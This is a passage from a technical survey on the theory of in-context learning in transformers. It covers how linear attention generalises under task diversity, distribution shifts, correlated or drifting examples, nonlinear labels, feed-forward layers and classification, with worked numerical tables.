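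At κ = 1 the gap is still large, because 100 random vectors in 100 dimensions cover the space very unevenly, and the layer shrinks its estimates too much in the poorly covered directions. The in-distribution error rises with the number of tasks because w has fewer possible values when the list is short.

For large κ the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ. The list predictor improves far more slowly because it does well on a new task only if the list contains a similar one, and the number of vectors needed for that grows exponentially with d. Because the layer can't store individual tasks, it can generalise from a list of moderate length. These results assume that new tasks come from the same Gaussian as the list.

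### When longer prompts increase the error

With few tasks and no penalty, lengthening the training and test prompts together may not reduce the error, even though more examples give a good predictor more information. The table shows values from the formulas of Lu and colleagues for κ = 0.5, τ = 5 and ρ = 0.01. For d = 100, this means 50 tasks and 50,000 training prompts.

| Examples per prompt, d = 100 | In-distribution error | New-task error |
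|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.81 |

On the training tasks the error falls steadily. On new tasks it reaches a minimum and then grows without limit.

The cause lies in the directions that the 50 tasks do not span. On a training prompt, β should be zero in these directions, but it has a small random component because the prompt is finite. An unpenalised fit uses these small components to reproduce noise in the training labels, and smaller components require larger weights. The large weights add little error on the training tasks because they multiply small numbers. A new task has a full-size component in these directions, so the same weights produce a large error. Longer prompts make the random components smaller and the weights larger.

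The result depends on whether the penalty goes to zero before or after the prompts become infinitely long. If the prompts become infinitely long first, the random components disappear, leaving nothing to fit in the unspanned directions. Removing the penalty afterwards gives a new-task error of 0.51 in this example. Lu and colleagues report that simulations with a tiny fixed penalty and long prompts follow the growing curve. A penalty that increased with prompt length would prevent the growth, but they leave open whether there is a good reason to choose one.

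Training on more tasks also solves the problem. With 200 tasks instead of 50 and everything else the same, the new-task error falls to 0.015 as the prompts grow. For τ < 1, the in-distribution error can also grow without limit, but only when κ = τ.

### Why the transformer needs more tasks than the layer

Raventós and colleagues repeated their experiment in 16 and 32 dimensions, with proportionally longer prompts and the same signal-to-noise ratio. The threshold rose from about 2¹⁴ tasks to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. It thus grew in proportion to d, as in the theory of the linear layer, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially. However, the transformer's threshold is about 2,000 tasks per dimension, while the linear layer's transition is at one task per dimension.

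The two numbers differ partly because they measure different things. The transition at κ = 1 is where the gap in error closes for very long prompts. The transformer's threshold is where additional training stops pulling the model toward the list predictor, and its error on new tasks had already fallen a long way before that point. But the two models also differ at the same κ. With 64 tasks in eight dimensions, or κ = 8, the transformer still behaved like the list predictor, while the formulas for the linear layer with N = 2d and unlimited prompts give a gap of only about 0.02 of the label variance.

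The transformer's ability to store individual tasks probably accounts for much of this. Adding layers to the small transformer or widening its embeddings raised its threshold, while widening the larger one made no difference. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also worsened the predictions. The linear layer has no comparable ability, so its theory describes a failure to cover all directions rather than the recall of particular tasks. The training method may also matter, because Lu and colleagues found a transition near κ = 1 in a softmax transformer trained on a fixed set of prompts.

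## Test prompts that differ from the training prompts

The trained layer predicts x_q·G⁻¹β on any prompt, even one that training would never have produced. Zhang and colleagues use this formula to study three changes. In a task shift, the labels follow a different rule than in training. In a query shift, the query input comes from a different distribution than the example inputs. In a covariate shift, all the inputs come from a different distribution than in training. With long prompts, the layer still predicts well under task and query shifts, but not under covariate shifts.

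### New tasks and new queries

With long prompts, the layer's weight vector G⁻¹β is close to the task vector w, whatever distribution w was drawn from. If a task vector is 100 times longer than usual, the labels, β and the prediction are all 100 times larger, so the normalised error stays the same. The small transformer of Garg and colleagues lacks this property, since its error rose about 50-fold when they tripled the task vector's length.

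The layer applies the same weight vector to every query, so a new query distribution only changes how much each of the vector's errors contributes to the prediction error. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, and all prompts contain 10 examples. The normalised error, averaged over tasks, is 0.21 for queries from the training distribution, 0.17 for queries along the first axis, and 0.55 for queries along the second, where the layer shrinks its estimate more. With 1,000 examples per prompt, the error along the second axis is 0.01.

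The result is different when the query depends on the examples. With ten examples in 20 dimensions, the subspace orthogonal to every example input has at least ten dimensions. If the query lies in this subspace and A is a multiple of the identity, the prediction is exactly zero, because β is a linear combination of the example inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that the transformer of Garg and colleagues behaved the same way. It is hard to call this a failure, because the examples contain no information about w in the query's direction, and ridge regression also predicts zero.

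### Rescaled inputs

Multiplying every input by c, including the query, while keeping the task vector fixed also multiplies the labels by c. This multiplies β, the average of label times input, by c². With very long prompts, the layer then estimates the task vector as c²w instead of w, so the normalised error is (c² − 1)².

| c | Layer's estimate, very long prompts | Error, very long prompts | Error, d = 20, N = M = 40 |
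|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25w | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 1 | w | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 4w | 9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 9w | 64 | 42 |

Least squares has no error in any of these cases, because S also grows by c² and its inverse cancels the growth of β. The layer's matrix A stays the same, so it doesn't cancel that growth. In both columns of errors, the layer does worse than always predicting zero once c² exceeds 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a transformer can make much the same predictions as least squares in some settings without running the same algorithm.

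A covariate shift can also increase the error without changing the total variance. Suppose the variances are 1 and 0.1 in training but 0.1 and 1 at test. The layer still multiplies the second coordinate of β by about 10, although the correct factor is now 1, and with long prompts the normalised error is 74. Rescaling each prompt's inputs to a standard size would fix the problem with c but not this one, because correcting it requires the inverse of S. Training on prompts with many different covariances is not enough either, since the layer must still use one matrix for all of them.

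The error from a shift occasionally cancels another error. The layer trained on 40 examples in 20 dimensions multiplies β by 40/61, which leaves an error of 0.12 even on infinitely long prompts. If the test inputs are 23% larger than the training inputs, c² is 61/40, which cancels the factor of 40/61 and removes this error.

### When training and test tasks favour different directions

The layer's tolerance of new tasks rests on long prompts. With prompts of ordinary length, the layer shrinks β by an amount that depends on the training tasks, and a new task can lie in a direction that it shrinks too much. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculate the resulting error. The inputs vary equally in all directions. The k training tasks come from a Gaussian with covariance C_train, and the test tasks come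 from a Gaussian with covariance C_test. In the same high-dimensional limit that Lu and colleagues use, the error is

e_scalar + (1/d) tr(C_test K).

The scalar part depends on the test tasks only through their total variance. The other part measures misalignment. K has the same eigenvectors as C_train, but its eigenvalues are in the opposite order, so it is largest in the directions where the training tasks varied least. Letey and colleagues prove this ordering when there are more training prompts than weights (τ > 1) and conjecture it when there are fewer.

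When tasks and prompts are plentiful, the layer multiplies β by v/(v + q) in a direction where the training tasks have variance v, as it does with a short task list. Here q = (1 + ρ)/α if the average of v is 1. The layer therefore misses a fraction q/(v + q) of a test task's component in that direction, and the square of this fraction is K's eigenvalue for that direction. The scalar part consists of the label noise and the error from the random variation of β.

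For example, let N = 2d with no noise, and let the training tasks have variance 1.8 in half of the directions and 0.2 in the other half. The table compares a layer trained on these tasks with one trained on tasks that have equal variance in every direction. All the test distributions have the same total variance.

| Test tasks | Error, unequal training tasks | Error, equal training tasks |
|---|---|---|
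| Strong half only | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Variances 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Equal in all directions | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Weak half only | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The layer with unequal training tasks has lower error on tasks from the strong half than on its own training distribution. Letey and colleagues show that this holds generally for τ > 1. For a given training distribution and total test variance, the error is lowest when every test task lies along the strongest training direction.

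A more obvious measure of mismatch, tr(C_test C_train⁻¹), also gives most weight to the directions that varied least in training, but it grows without limit as the training variance in a direction goes to zero. With plentiful data, the layer's loss in that direction stays bounded, because at worst the layer ignores the direction. K also reflects the prompt length and the numbers of tasks and prompts, which determine how well training can distinguish a weak direction from noise. The measure based on K also ranked test distributions in almost the same order as the error of a small softmax transformer did.

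#### Why more training tasks can hurt

Letey and colleagues ran simulations in 120 dimensions with test tasks along single directions, and the results matched their formula. As the number of training tasks increased, the error fell on well-aligned test tasks but could rise throughout on badly aligned ones.

This happens in the extreme case where the training tasks vary only in one half of the dimensions and the test tasks only in the other half, again with N = 2d, no noise and unlimited prompts. With a single training task, the layer responds to only one direction, so it predicts almost zero on the test tasks and has an error of about 1. With many training tasks, it responds to half of all directions. These directions contain no part of a test task, but β has random components along them, which now enter the prediction and raise the error to 1.16. On new tasks from the half that training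 covered, the same increase in training tasks lowers the error from about 1 to 0.20.

#### Why the test distribution is not always the best to train on

With unlimited prompts and tasks, no training distribution gives a lower test error than the test distribution, because training on the test distribution minimises that error directly. This argument fails when there are few training tasks. Suppose there is only one and the prompts are long, so that the layer recovers only the part of a test task that lies along the training task. If the test tasks have variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along four axes, a training task along the first axis captures 40% of the test variance. A training task drawn from the test distribution captures less, because it almost certainly points partly along directions with lower variance.

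Letey and colleagues find the same effect when the variances of the test tasks follow a power law. With few training tasks, choosing training variances that fall off more steeply than the test variances helps, although too steep a decline leaves out directions that matter. The advantage fades as the number of training tasks grows.

### Tasks that training could not have produced

The previous examples concern directions that are common or rare in training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity* considers tasks with zero probability under the training distribution. Its training tasks come from a mixture of Gaussians, each confined to its own subspace. In the simplest three-dimensional case, every training task lies along either the first axis or the second. The task (2, −1, 0) never occurs in training, yet the layer's error on it falls to the noise level as prompts get longer. The paper proves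 the same result for test subspaces at any angle between orthogonal training subspaces.

This is because A depends on the training tasks only through the average of wwᵀ. Tasks along two separate axes give the same average as suitably scaled Gaussian tasks that fill the whole plane, so training produces the same layer in both cases. Generalisation relies on the assumption that the test task lies in the span of the training tasks.

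If the test subspace makes an angle θ with the span of the training tasks, the layer's error is sin²θ times the label variance, plus the noise. The first term is a quarter of the label variance at 30 degrees and all of it at 90 degrees. This result depends on the order of two limits, because the paper gives the training tasks a small variance ε in every direction and lets ε go to zero before the prompts become long. If ε stays fixed, long enough training prompts let the layer recover every direction. For example, suppose tasks in 20 dimensions have variance 1 in ten directions and 0.01 in the other ten. The layer then recovers half of a task's component in the low-variance directions once training prompts contain about 1,000 examples.

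In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with training tasks from a region of a different shape. They trained GPT-2-type transformers on ten-dimensional task vectors of length 1, all within an angle φ of a fixed vector. These vectors form a cap on the sphere, which grows to the whole sphere at φ = 180 degrees. Each prompt contained up to 50 examples, and the test tasks included some almost opposite the centre of the cap.

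With training caps of up to about 120 degrees, the models did well only on tasks from the cap. With wider caps, they did about equally well on the whole sphere, although training still left part of it out. Label noise with variance 0.25 raised the threshold to about 135 degrees. The threshold didn't change noticeably with the dimension or with the number of layers, which ranged from two to ten. With too few training tasks, the models failed on new tasks even inside the cap, and a wide cap needed more tasks than a narrow one.

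The models that specialised in a narrow cap beat least squares on short prompts with tasks from the cap. The Bayes-optimal predictor for a cap specialises completely, giving no weight to tasks outside it. The transformers did not match this predictor and so generalised further than it does, much as the transformers of Raventós and colleagues did when trained on many tasks.

No theorem explains the threshold at 120 degrees, and Goddard and colleagues call for an analytic theory. The reduced layer would not have such a threshold. Even a narrow cap contains vectors that span the whole space, so the layer recovers any task if the prompts are long enough. A cap smaller than the whole sphere also gives the task vectors a nonzero mean, which a richer layer could use on short prompts.

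### Examples that depend on one another

The theory so far assumes that a prompt's examples are independent and share one task vector. Both assumptions can fail for sequential data, where neighbouring inputs are often similar and the rule behind the labels can change over time.

#### Correlated inputs

Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, let the inputs in a prompt be correlated with one another, both in training and at test. If the query is independent of the examples, the layer's error is the same as with a shorter prompt of independent examples, whose length is

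M_eff = M (1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ).

k₂ is the sum of the squared correlations between every pair of positions, including each position with itself, divided by M. It equals 1 for independent inputs and is larger for correlated ones. This formula fits the role of β. Correlated inputs repeat one another's chance deviations, so random variation in S grows in proportion to k₂, while the label noise contributes the same amount as before.

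If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, k₂ is about 1.67. Without label noise, 100 examples are then equivalent to about 60 independent ones. If the correlation starts at 0.9 and falls by 10% with each further step, 1,000 examples are equivalent to only about 105. Least squares would still predict noiseless labels exactly, as long as the inputs span the space.

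The result assumes that k₂ stays bounded as prompts grow. If correlations span a fixed fraction of the prompt, the effective length stops growing, and simulations by Letey and colleagues no longer match the theory. When the query is also correlated with the examples, the error falls, because recent examples resemble the query and their labels help predict the answer. Softmax attention benefits from this much more than linear attention, which cannot give extra weight to the most relevant examples in the same way.

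#### Drifting tasks

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, let the task vector change from one example to the next according to

w_i = γw_{i−1} + e_i,

where γ is slightly below 1 and e_i is random. Plain linear attention weights all examples equally, although the early ones reflect an outdated task. Gated linear attention instead multiplies the contribution of an example j places before the query by g^j, where g is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. For any fixed g in this range, Qin and colleagues prove that gradient flow on the population loss reaches a global minimum from the same kind of starting weights as in the theorem for fixed tasks. They also derive the exact error, including on test prompts with a different length or rate of drift.

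For ten-dimensional inputs with equal variances and 100 examples per prompt, the error without drift is 0.10. If γ = 0.99 and the drift leaves the variance of the task vector unchanged, Qin and colleagues' formula gives an error of 0.53 for plain linear attention and 0.38 with a forgetting factor of g = 0.96. Stronger forgetting would follow the task more closely but leave too few examples to average over. They show that the best g is below 1 in two limiting cases, and their simulations are consistent with this.

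Generalisation is possible here because recent tasks resemble the current one. It is limited by the last random change e, which affects the answer but none of the examples. No method can predict the 2% of label variance that e accounts for in this case.

### A bound for whole families of distributions

Each result above considers one change in the prompts. *Ghost in the Kernel* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) instead borrows a framework from domain generalisation, the study of predictors that must work on data sources they have not seen. Each training context has its own distribution, from which its tokens are sampled, and that distribution is itself drawn at random from a distribution over distributions. A test context has a new distribution drawn in the same way, so the framework already includes shifts from one context to another.

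Their bound on the average squared distance from the best predictor is, up to logarithms and a constant factor,

n^(−a), with a = ξ/(2ξ + s/(s − 1)),

where n is the number of training contexts. The number s > 1 controls how far a context's distribution may differ from a Gaussian. More precisely, the ratio between their densities must have a bounded moment of order s. The number ξ describes how quickly the relevance of further input directions falls off. For s = 2 and ξ = 2 the exponent is 1/3, so halving the bound takes eight times as many contexts. A smaller s admits more distributions but slows the rate, and as s approaches 1 the exponent goes to zero.

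Liu and Zhou call the rate dimension-independent because its exponent does not contain d, although its constant does. The theorem also requires bounded fourth moments and n³ tokens in each context, where n is the number of contexts. With 100 contexts, each needs a million tokens.

This result is consistent with the reduced layer's failure on prompts with random covariances. Liu and Zhou study a much richer linear transformer, in which neural networks transform the tokens first and another nonlinear layer follows attention. They assume the best predictor belongs to a class of functions that this model can approximate. The corresponding assumption is false for the reduced layer with random covariances, and more training prompts don't help. The theorem also applies to the model with the lowest training error, and it doesn't show that gradient descent finds that model. The contexts contain inputs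 but no labels, so the setting differs from the regression test.

### Does a small training error say anything about other prompts?

A small error on the training distribution does not show that a model has learned a method that also works on other prompts. With long enough prompts, the trained layer's error on the training distribution is as close to zero as one likes, but doubling the inputs raises it to 9. Least squares has zero error both on the training distribution and when the inputs double. Once the layer's error is small enough, no test on training-like prompts could reliably distinguish the layer from least squares.

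The layer generalises to task vectors of any length or direction and to queries from almost any distribution, including many that never occurred in training, so a large shift is not necessarily harmful. In the formula for the layer's predictions, β stays close to Λw when the task or the query changes, so A remains the right correction. Rescaling the inputs breaks this relation, even if c is close to 1.

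If no prompt is more than B times as likely at test as in training, the test error is at most B times the training error. For whole prompts, however, B is usually enormous. A 20-dimensional prompt with 40 examples and a query contains 820 input numbers, and shrinking them all by 10% at test makes B more than 10³⁷. If the inputs grow instead, no finite B exists. Liu and Zhou avoid this problem by bounding density ratios for single tokens and drawing the test contexts from the same family as the training contexts.

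Softmax attention can fail in a similar way. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one softmax layer whose inputs come from a fixed list of perpendicular unit vectors. The layer learns by gradient descent to find the examples with the same input as the query and copy their label. The test prompts use a different set of perpendicular unit vectors. Slight changes to the vectors do little harm, but if the new vectors are perpendicular to all the old ones, the layer gives every example the same weight and does no better than a random guess. The layer can also weight all examples equally when the old and new vectors span the same space. This happens if the query is a new vector that points along the average of the old ones, even when its exact answer appears in the prompt.

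## Nonlinear labels, nonzero means and the feed-forward layer

For a given set of examples, the reduced layer's prediction x_q·Aβ is a linear function of the query input. If the labels follow a nonlinear rule such as sin(w·x), the layer can at best approximate it linearly. The layer also can't store a weight vector that all tasks share, which would help if the task vectors clustered around a nonzero mean. In a standard transformer, a feed-forward layer follows each attention layer and applies the same trained function to every token separately. Adding such a layer can remove both limits, but proofs about training then need stronger simplifications.

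### The linear part of a nonlinear rule

Suppose the labels are y = f(z) with z = w·x, where w has length 1 and the inputs vary equally in all directions with variance 1. Then z is a standard Gaussian variable. Statisticians call this a single-index model, because the label depends on the input only through the single number z. To separate the linear part of f from the rest, one can write f as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials:

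h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6, and so on.

For Gaussian z, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, and the square of each averages to 1. The weight a_m of h_m is therefore the average of f(z)h_m(z), and the mean square of the labels is the sum of all a_m². The linear part of f is a₁z, which can be large even when the formula for f has no linear term. For example, the linear part of f(z) = z³ is 3z.

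In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey and colleagues derive the reduced layer's error on such labels. It equals the error on linear labels with task vector a₁w and noise of variance

ρ + Σ_{m≠1} a_m².

The layer thus learns only the linear part of f. The remainder, f(z) − a₁z, has the same effect as label noise because it is uncorrelated with the input. Its product with x averages to zero over many examples, so it adds only random variation to β, and this variation shrinks as the prompt grows. The query's own label also contains a remainder, which no linear function of x_q can predict. The derivation is heuristic and assumes a large d, but simulations with sine labels in 64 dimensions support it.

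For f(z) = sin z, a₁ is e^(−1/2), or about 0.607. The linear part accounts for 0.368 of the total label variance of 0.432, and the remaining 0.064 acts as noise. The best linear predictor has an error of 0.064, about 15% of the label variance, and the layer can't do better however much data it receives. With two examples per dimension and unlimited training prompts, the normalised error is 0.46, compared with 0.33 for noiseless linear labels.

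The error also depends on the length of the task vectors. If they are twice as long, the labels are sin(2z), and the linear part accounts for only 0.073 of the total label variance of 0.500. The layer then fails to explain 85% of the variance instead of 15%.

For f(z) = z² − 1, the linear part is zero. The inputs x and −x have the same label, so the products y_i x_i average to zero for every task vector. The best A is therefore zero, so the layer always predicts zero and its error equals the label variance, which is 2. Unpenalised training on a finite set of prompts makes the predictions worse because the layer fits noise. The error is then 2/(1 − τ) for τ < 1 and 2τ/(τ − 1) for τ > 1, regardless of prompt length or the number of tasks. At τ = 2, with twice as many prompts as weights, the error is 4, double that of always predicting zero.

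Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025), in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, prove that linear attention layers, however many are stacked, cannot have lower error than the best linear predictor. In their model, the other tokens receive no information from the query token, so each layer acts on the query token as a linear map computed from the examples. The final prediction is therefore still linear in x_q.

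### A learned starting point for nonzero means

Now suppose the labels are linear again, but the task vectors vary around a nonzero mean w₀. In one dimension, suppose w₀ = 10, the current task is w = 11, and the squared inputs in the prompt average S = 0.8. With A = 1, the reduced layer estimates w as Sw = 8.8. A method that starts from 10 and uses the examples only to correct the difference would estimate 10 + 0.8·(11 − 10) = 10.8.

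To start from w₀, the layer would have to add w₀·x_q to its prediction, whatever the examples are. But each of the four terms in the output of linear attention multiplies the query by averages over the prompt, which vary randomly. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, prove that no setting of the weights avoids the resulting error. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction and every prompt has N examples, the best linear attention layer has an error at least

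2|w₀|² / (3(N + 1))

higher than the best layer with a linear feed-forward layer after it.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are 20 dimensions, 40 noiseless examples, deviations from the mean with variance 1, and a mean of 10 in every coordinate. The lowest possible error with the feed-forward layer is 6.9. Linear attention alone has an error of at least 39, while ignoring the examples and always predicting w₀·x_q would give an error of only 20. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett call the gap irreducible because no weights can remove it at a given prompt length, though it shrinks in proportion to 1/N as prompts grow.

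The feed-forward layer in this result is only a matrix, with no nonlinear function. It helps because of the skip connection, the added copy of E that contributed nothing to the reduced layer's prediction. The copy preserves x_q, and the feed-forward matrix can then add w₀·x_q to the entry that holds the prediction. The whole block, which they call a linear transformer block, can compute

x_q·(w₀ + A(β − Sw₀)).

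This is one preconditioned gradient step from w₀, instead of from zero, on the prompt's least-squares loss. With noiseless labels, β − Sw₀ equals S(w − w₀), so the model only has to estimate the deviation from the mean, w − w₀. The lowest possible error is therefore the same for every w₀.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that every optimal block makes these predictions. They also prove that gradient flow on the population loss finds the best starting vector and the best A, even though the loss is not convex. This flow updates the starting vector and A directly, not the block's separate attention and feed-forward matrices.

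The prompt can also supply the starting point. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) replace the zero in the query token with an initial guess v·x_q and train v along with the attention weights. When v equals w₀, a single attention head can perform the same gradient step without a feed-forward layer. For infinitely long prompts, they show that this setting is a stationary point of the loss, but they do not prove that it is the best one or that training reaches it. Without the guess, using more than d + 1 heads does not lower the best achievable error, and in their experiments these models still had higher error than the gradient step.

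Xie and colleagues also state that if the mean is nonzero, linear attention without the guess has no nontrivial stationary point on infinitely long prompts. This can't be correct as stated, because on such prompts β equals Λw, so A = Λ⁻¹ predicts every noiseless label exactly. The loss is then zero, and so is the gradient. The guess matters for finite prompts, where S differs from Λ.

### Nonlinear features before attention

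A feed-forward layer with a nonlinear function can handle labels such as z² − 1 if it comes before attention. In two dimensions, with a task vector of length 1,

(w·x)² − 1 = w₁²(x₁² − 1) + 2w₁w₂·x₁x₂ + w₂²(x₂² − 1).

The label is nonlinear in x but linear in the three features x₁² − 1, x₁x₂ and x₂² − 1. Once the feed-forward layer has computed these features, linear attention can solve the task as an ordinary linear regression. Sun and colleagues construct such a layer by multiplying linear functions of the input, as the gated layers of many current language models do. The regression then has more coefficients to fit. A general quadratic function of 20 inputs has 231, compared with 20 for a linear function, so the prompt needs on the order of d² examples for d inputs. The tokens must also be wide enough to hold every feature.

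*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks in which attention itself computes polynomial or spline features. These constructions do not show that training finds suitable features.

#### Training the features

*Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyses training for labels that are linear combinations of k unknown features. The features are the same in every task, and only their weights change. The model is a feed-forward layer with k outputs, followed by linear attention. To make the analysis possible, Kim and Suzuki assume that the feed-forward layer is infinitely wide, that prompts are infinitely long, and that the attention matrix always has its best value for the current features, as if it trained infinitely fast. The loss then depends only on the feed-forward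 layer.

They prove that this loss has no bad local minima. From any point that is not a global minimum, the loss decreases or curves downward in some direction. Training could still stall at a saddle point. They show that it avoids these from almost all starting points, but note that this part is hard to make fully rigorous. Their speed guarantees apply to a modified training process that sometimes replaces a fraction of the neurons with new random ones.

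At a global minimum, the learned features equal the true ones up to an invertible linear map, which the attention matrix can undo. The model then predicts every new combination of the features exactly. Because the prompts are infinitely long, the result doesn't show how many examples a new task requires.

Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, bound the number of examples. Their labels follow single-index models whose polynomial f can vary between tasks. The task vectors lie in an unknown subspace of dimension r, much smaller than d. The polynomials have no constant or linear Hermite part, so the reduced layer would learn nothing from these prompts.

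Training has two stages. The first takes one gradient step on the feed-forward layer from random weights, which turns its neurons toward the r-dimensional subspace. The second freezes these weights, draws new random offsets for the neurons, and fits the attention matrix by solving a convex problem with a penalty. On a new prompt, attention estimates the coefficients of a polynomial in r dimensions by averaging products of labels and features, as β does for linear labels.

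The required prompt length depends on r but not on d, whereas any method that sees only the prompt needs at least on the order of d examples to find w. This advantage requires the number of training tasks to grow as a power of d. The guarantee is far from practical, since for r = 8 and polynomials of degree 4, the bound becomes useful only for prompts with more than about 10¹⁴ examples. A GPT-2-type transformer that Oko and colleagues trained with these values did well on much shorter prompts, and its error hardly changed between d = 16 and d = 64.

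*Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) analyses a model that also updates its feed-forward layer on each test prompt, and proves that the model's error on single-index tasks approaches zero as the prompt grows.

### A nonlinear readout after attention

If all tasks share the same function f, a model can handle the nonlinearity more efficiently than by adding features. Linear attention can estimate w·x_q from the linear part of the labels, and a trained function of this one number can then supply the nonlinearity. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) calls this design a feature learner and compares it with a kernel learner, which applies fixed nonlinear features before linear attention.

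Suppose the labels are noiseless and have mean 0 and variance 1, training prompts and tasks are unlimited, and every prompt has αd examples. The feature learner's error is then

1 − Σ_{m≥1} a_m² rᵐ, where r = a₁²/(a₁² + 1/α).

Here r measures how accurately attention estimates w·x_q, and it approaches 1 as prompts grow. Without the readout, only the m = 1 term of the sum remains. For sine labels, rescaled to variance 1, the formula gives these errors:

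| Examples per dimension | Linear attention alone | With the trained readout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 0.15 | 0 |

The readout removes the error floor, but it helps little on short prompts, where the estimate of w·x_q is poor. If d is large, a kernel learner with linear and cubic features would do no better than linear attention alone at the finite prompt lengths in the table, because it has to estimate the cubic part separately for each task, which takes on the order of d³ examples.

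The kernel learner also needs more training prompts, because its attention matrix has D² entries, where D is the number of features. In experiments with d = 32 and all linear and quadratic features, D was 559. The matrix therefore had about 312,000 entries, compared with 1,024 for the feature learner. The linear part carried 75% of the label variance and the quadratic part 25%. With 24 training tasks and 1,024 examples per prompt, the errors were:

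| Training prompts | Tasks | Kernel learner | Feature learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Training | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 36,864 | New | 0.675 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | Training | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 1,200,000 | New | 0.657 | 0.354 |

With enough prompts, the kernel learner became more accurate on the training tasks but remained much worse on new ones. A likely reason is that 24 tasks cover a far smaller share of a 559-dimensional feature space than of the original 32 dimensions.

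The feature learner's readout is fitted to the prompt length used in training, so longer test prompts can increase its error, whereas they always reduce the kernel learner's error. The feature learner also needs f to have a linear part. For f(z) = z² − 1, which has none, attention passes no information about the task to the readout. Gu and colleagues exclude such functions.

Training again has two stages. The first fits the attention matrix with a fixed readout. The second freezes the attention matrix and fits the readout on an idealised, unlimited supply of fresh prompts. The formulas for finite training sets come from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but the dependence on prompt length is proved. Training both parts together remains an open problem.

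### Classification

Many in-context tasks require predicting a class instead of a number. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) sets the label to 1 with probability σ(b w·x) and to 0 otherwise, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and b sets how strongly the input determines the label. The paper turns the output of linear attention into a probability with a softmax over the two classes, which is the same as applying σ. Training minimises the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The paper fits the reduced layer's weights directly on a finite set of prompts, which makes the problem convex.

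For large d, the output before the softmax behaves like g·b(w·x_q) plus random noise. The factor g determines how confident the predictions are. If it is too large, the probabilities are too extreme, even when the model correctly identifies the more likely class. Part of the noise comes from the limited number of examples in the test prompt. The rest comes from the limited number of training prompts, which makes A deviate from a multiple of the identity. As both numbers grow, g approaches 1, the noise disappears, and the model gives the true probability. Unlike with sine labels, the error has no floor, because the readout has the same shape as the rule that generates the labels.

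With too few training prompts, some setting of the weights classifies every training query correctly. Scaling up these weights keeps lowering the loss, so without a penalty, no finite weights minimize it. If the labels carried no signal, this would happen below 2d² prompts, twice the number at which the regression error peaks. A stronger signal raises the threshold. Rysmakhanov and colleagues derive these results informally, and their simulations agree closely.

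Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, study gradient descent when no finite matrix minimises the loss. Their labels are +1 and −1, and the inputs of the two classes vary around opposite centres, μ and −μ, with a new μ for each task. They also train only the matrix A. Its entries grow without limit, but its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest matrix for which every training prediction has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, prove that a single-layer transformer trained on a similar task converges to a global optimum under certain assumptions.

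For noise with variance 1 in every direction, Frei and Vardi's theorem requires |μ| to be well above √d in training, but one example per training prompt is enough. With on the order of d training tasks, the trained classifier can also handle test tasks whose classes are much closer together. If |μ| in the test task is somewhat above d^(1/4), the classifier needs only one example. It also tolerates wrong labels in the test prompt, although the training labels were all correct.

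In some cases the classifier reproduces those wrong labels and still classifies new inputs well, which Frei and Vardi call benign overfitting in context. For example, let A be the identity, d = 10,000 and |μ| = 30, and suppose the prompt has five examples, one of them mislabelled. If the query repeats the mislabelled input, that example contributes its inner product with itself, about 10,900, toward the wrong label. The other four together contribute only about 3,600 toward the right label, so the classifier returns the wrong one. For a new input, the four correctly labelled examples outweigh the mislabelled one by about 2,700, while the random variation is about 250, so the prediction is almost certainly right. If |μ| were 100, the four correctly labelled examples would outweigh the mislabelled one even on its own input, and the classifier would return the right label.

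## Softmax attention and several layers

Most of the theory so far covers a single attention layer without softmax, while real transformers have softmax and many layers. Researchers have proved that training converges with either softmax or multiple layers added, but only under assumptions that are in some ways stronger than those for a single linear layer.

### What the softmax changes

The reduced layer's prediction x_q·Aβ depends on the examples only through the average β. With the softmax, and with the labels as values, the prediction becomes

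Σ y_i exp(x_i·Qx_q) / Σ exp(x_i·Qx_q),

where Q is the trained matrix. The weight of each example now depends on the query in its own way, so no fixed list of averages can stand in for the examples. The loss is also harder to compute, because the prediction is now a ratio with a random denominator instead of a polynomial.

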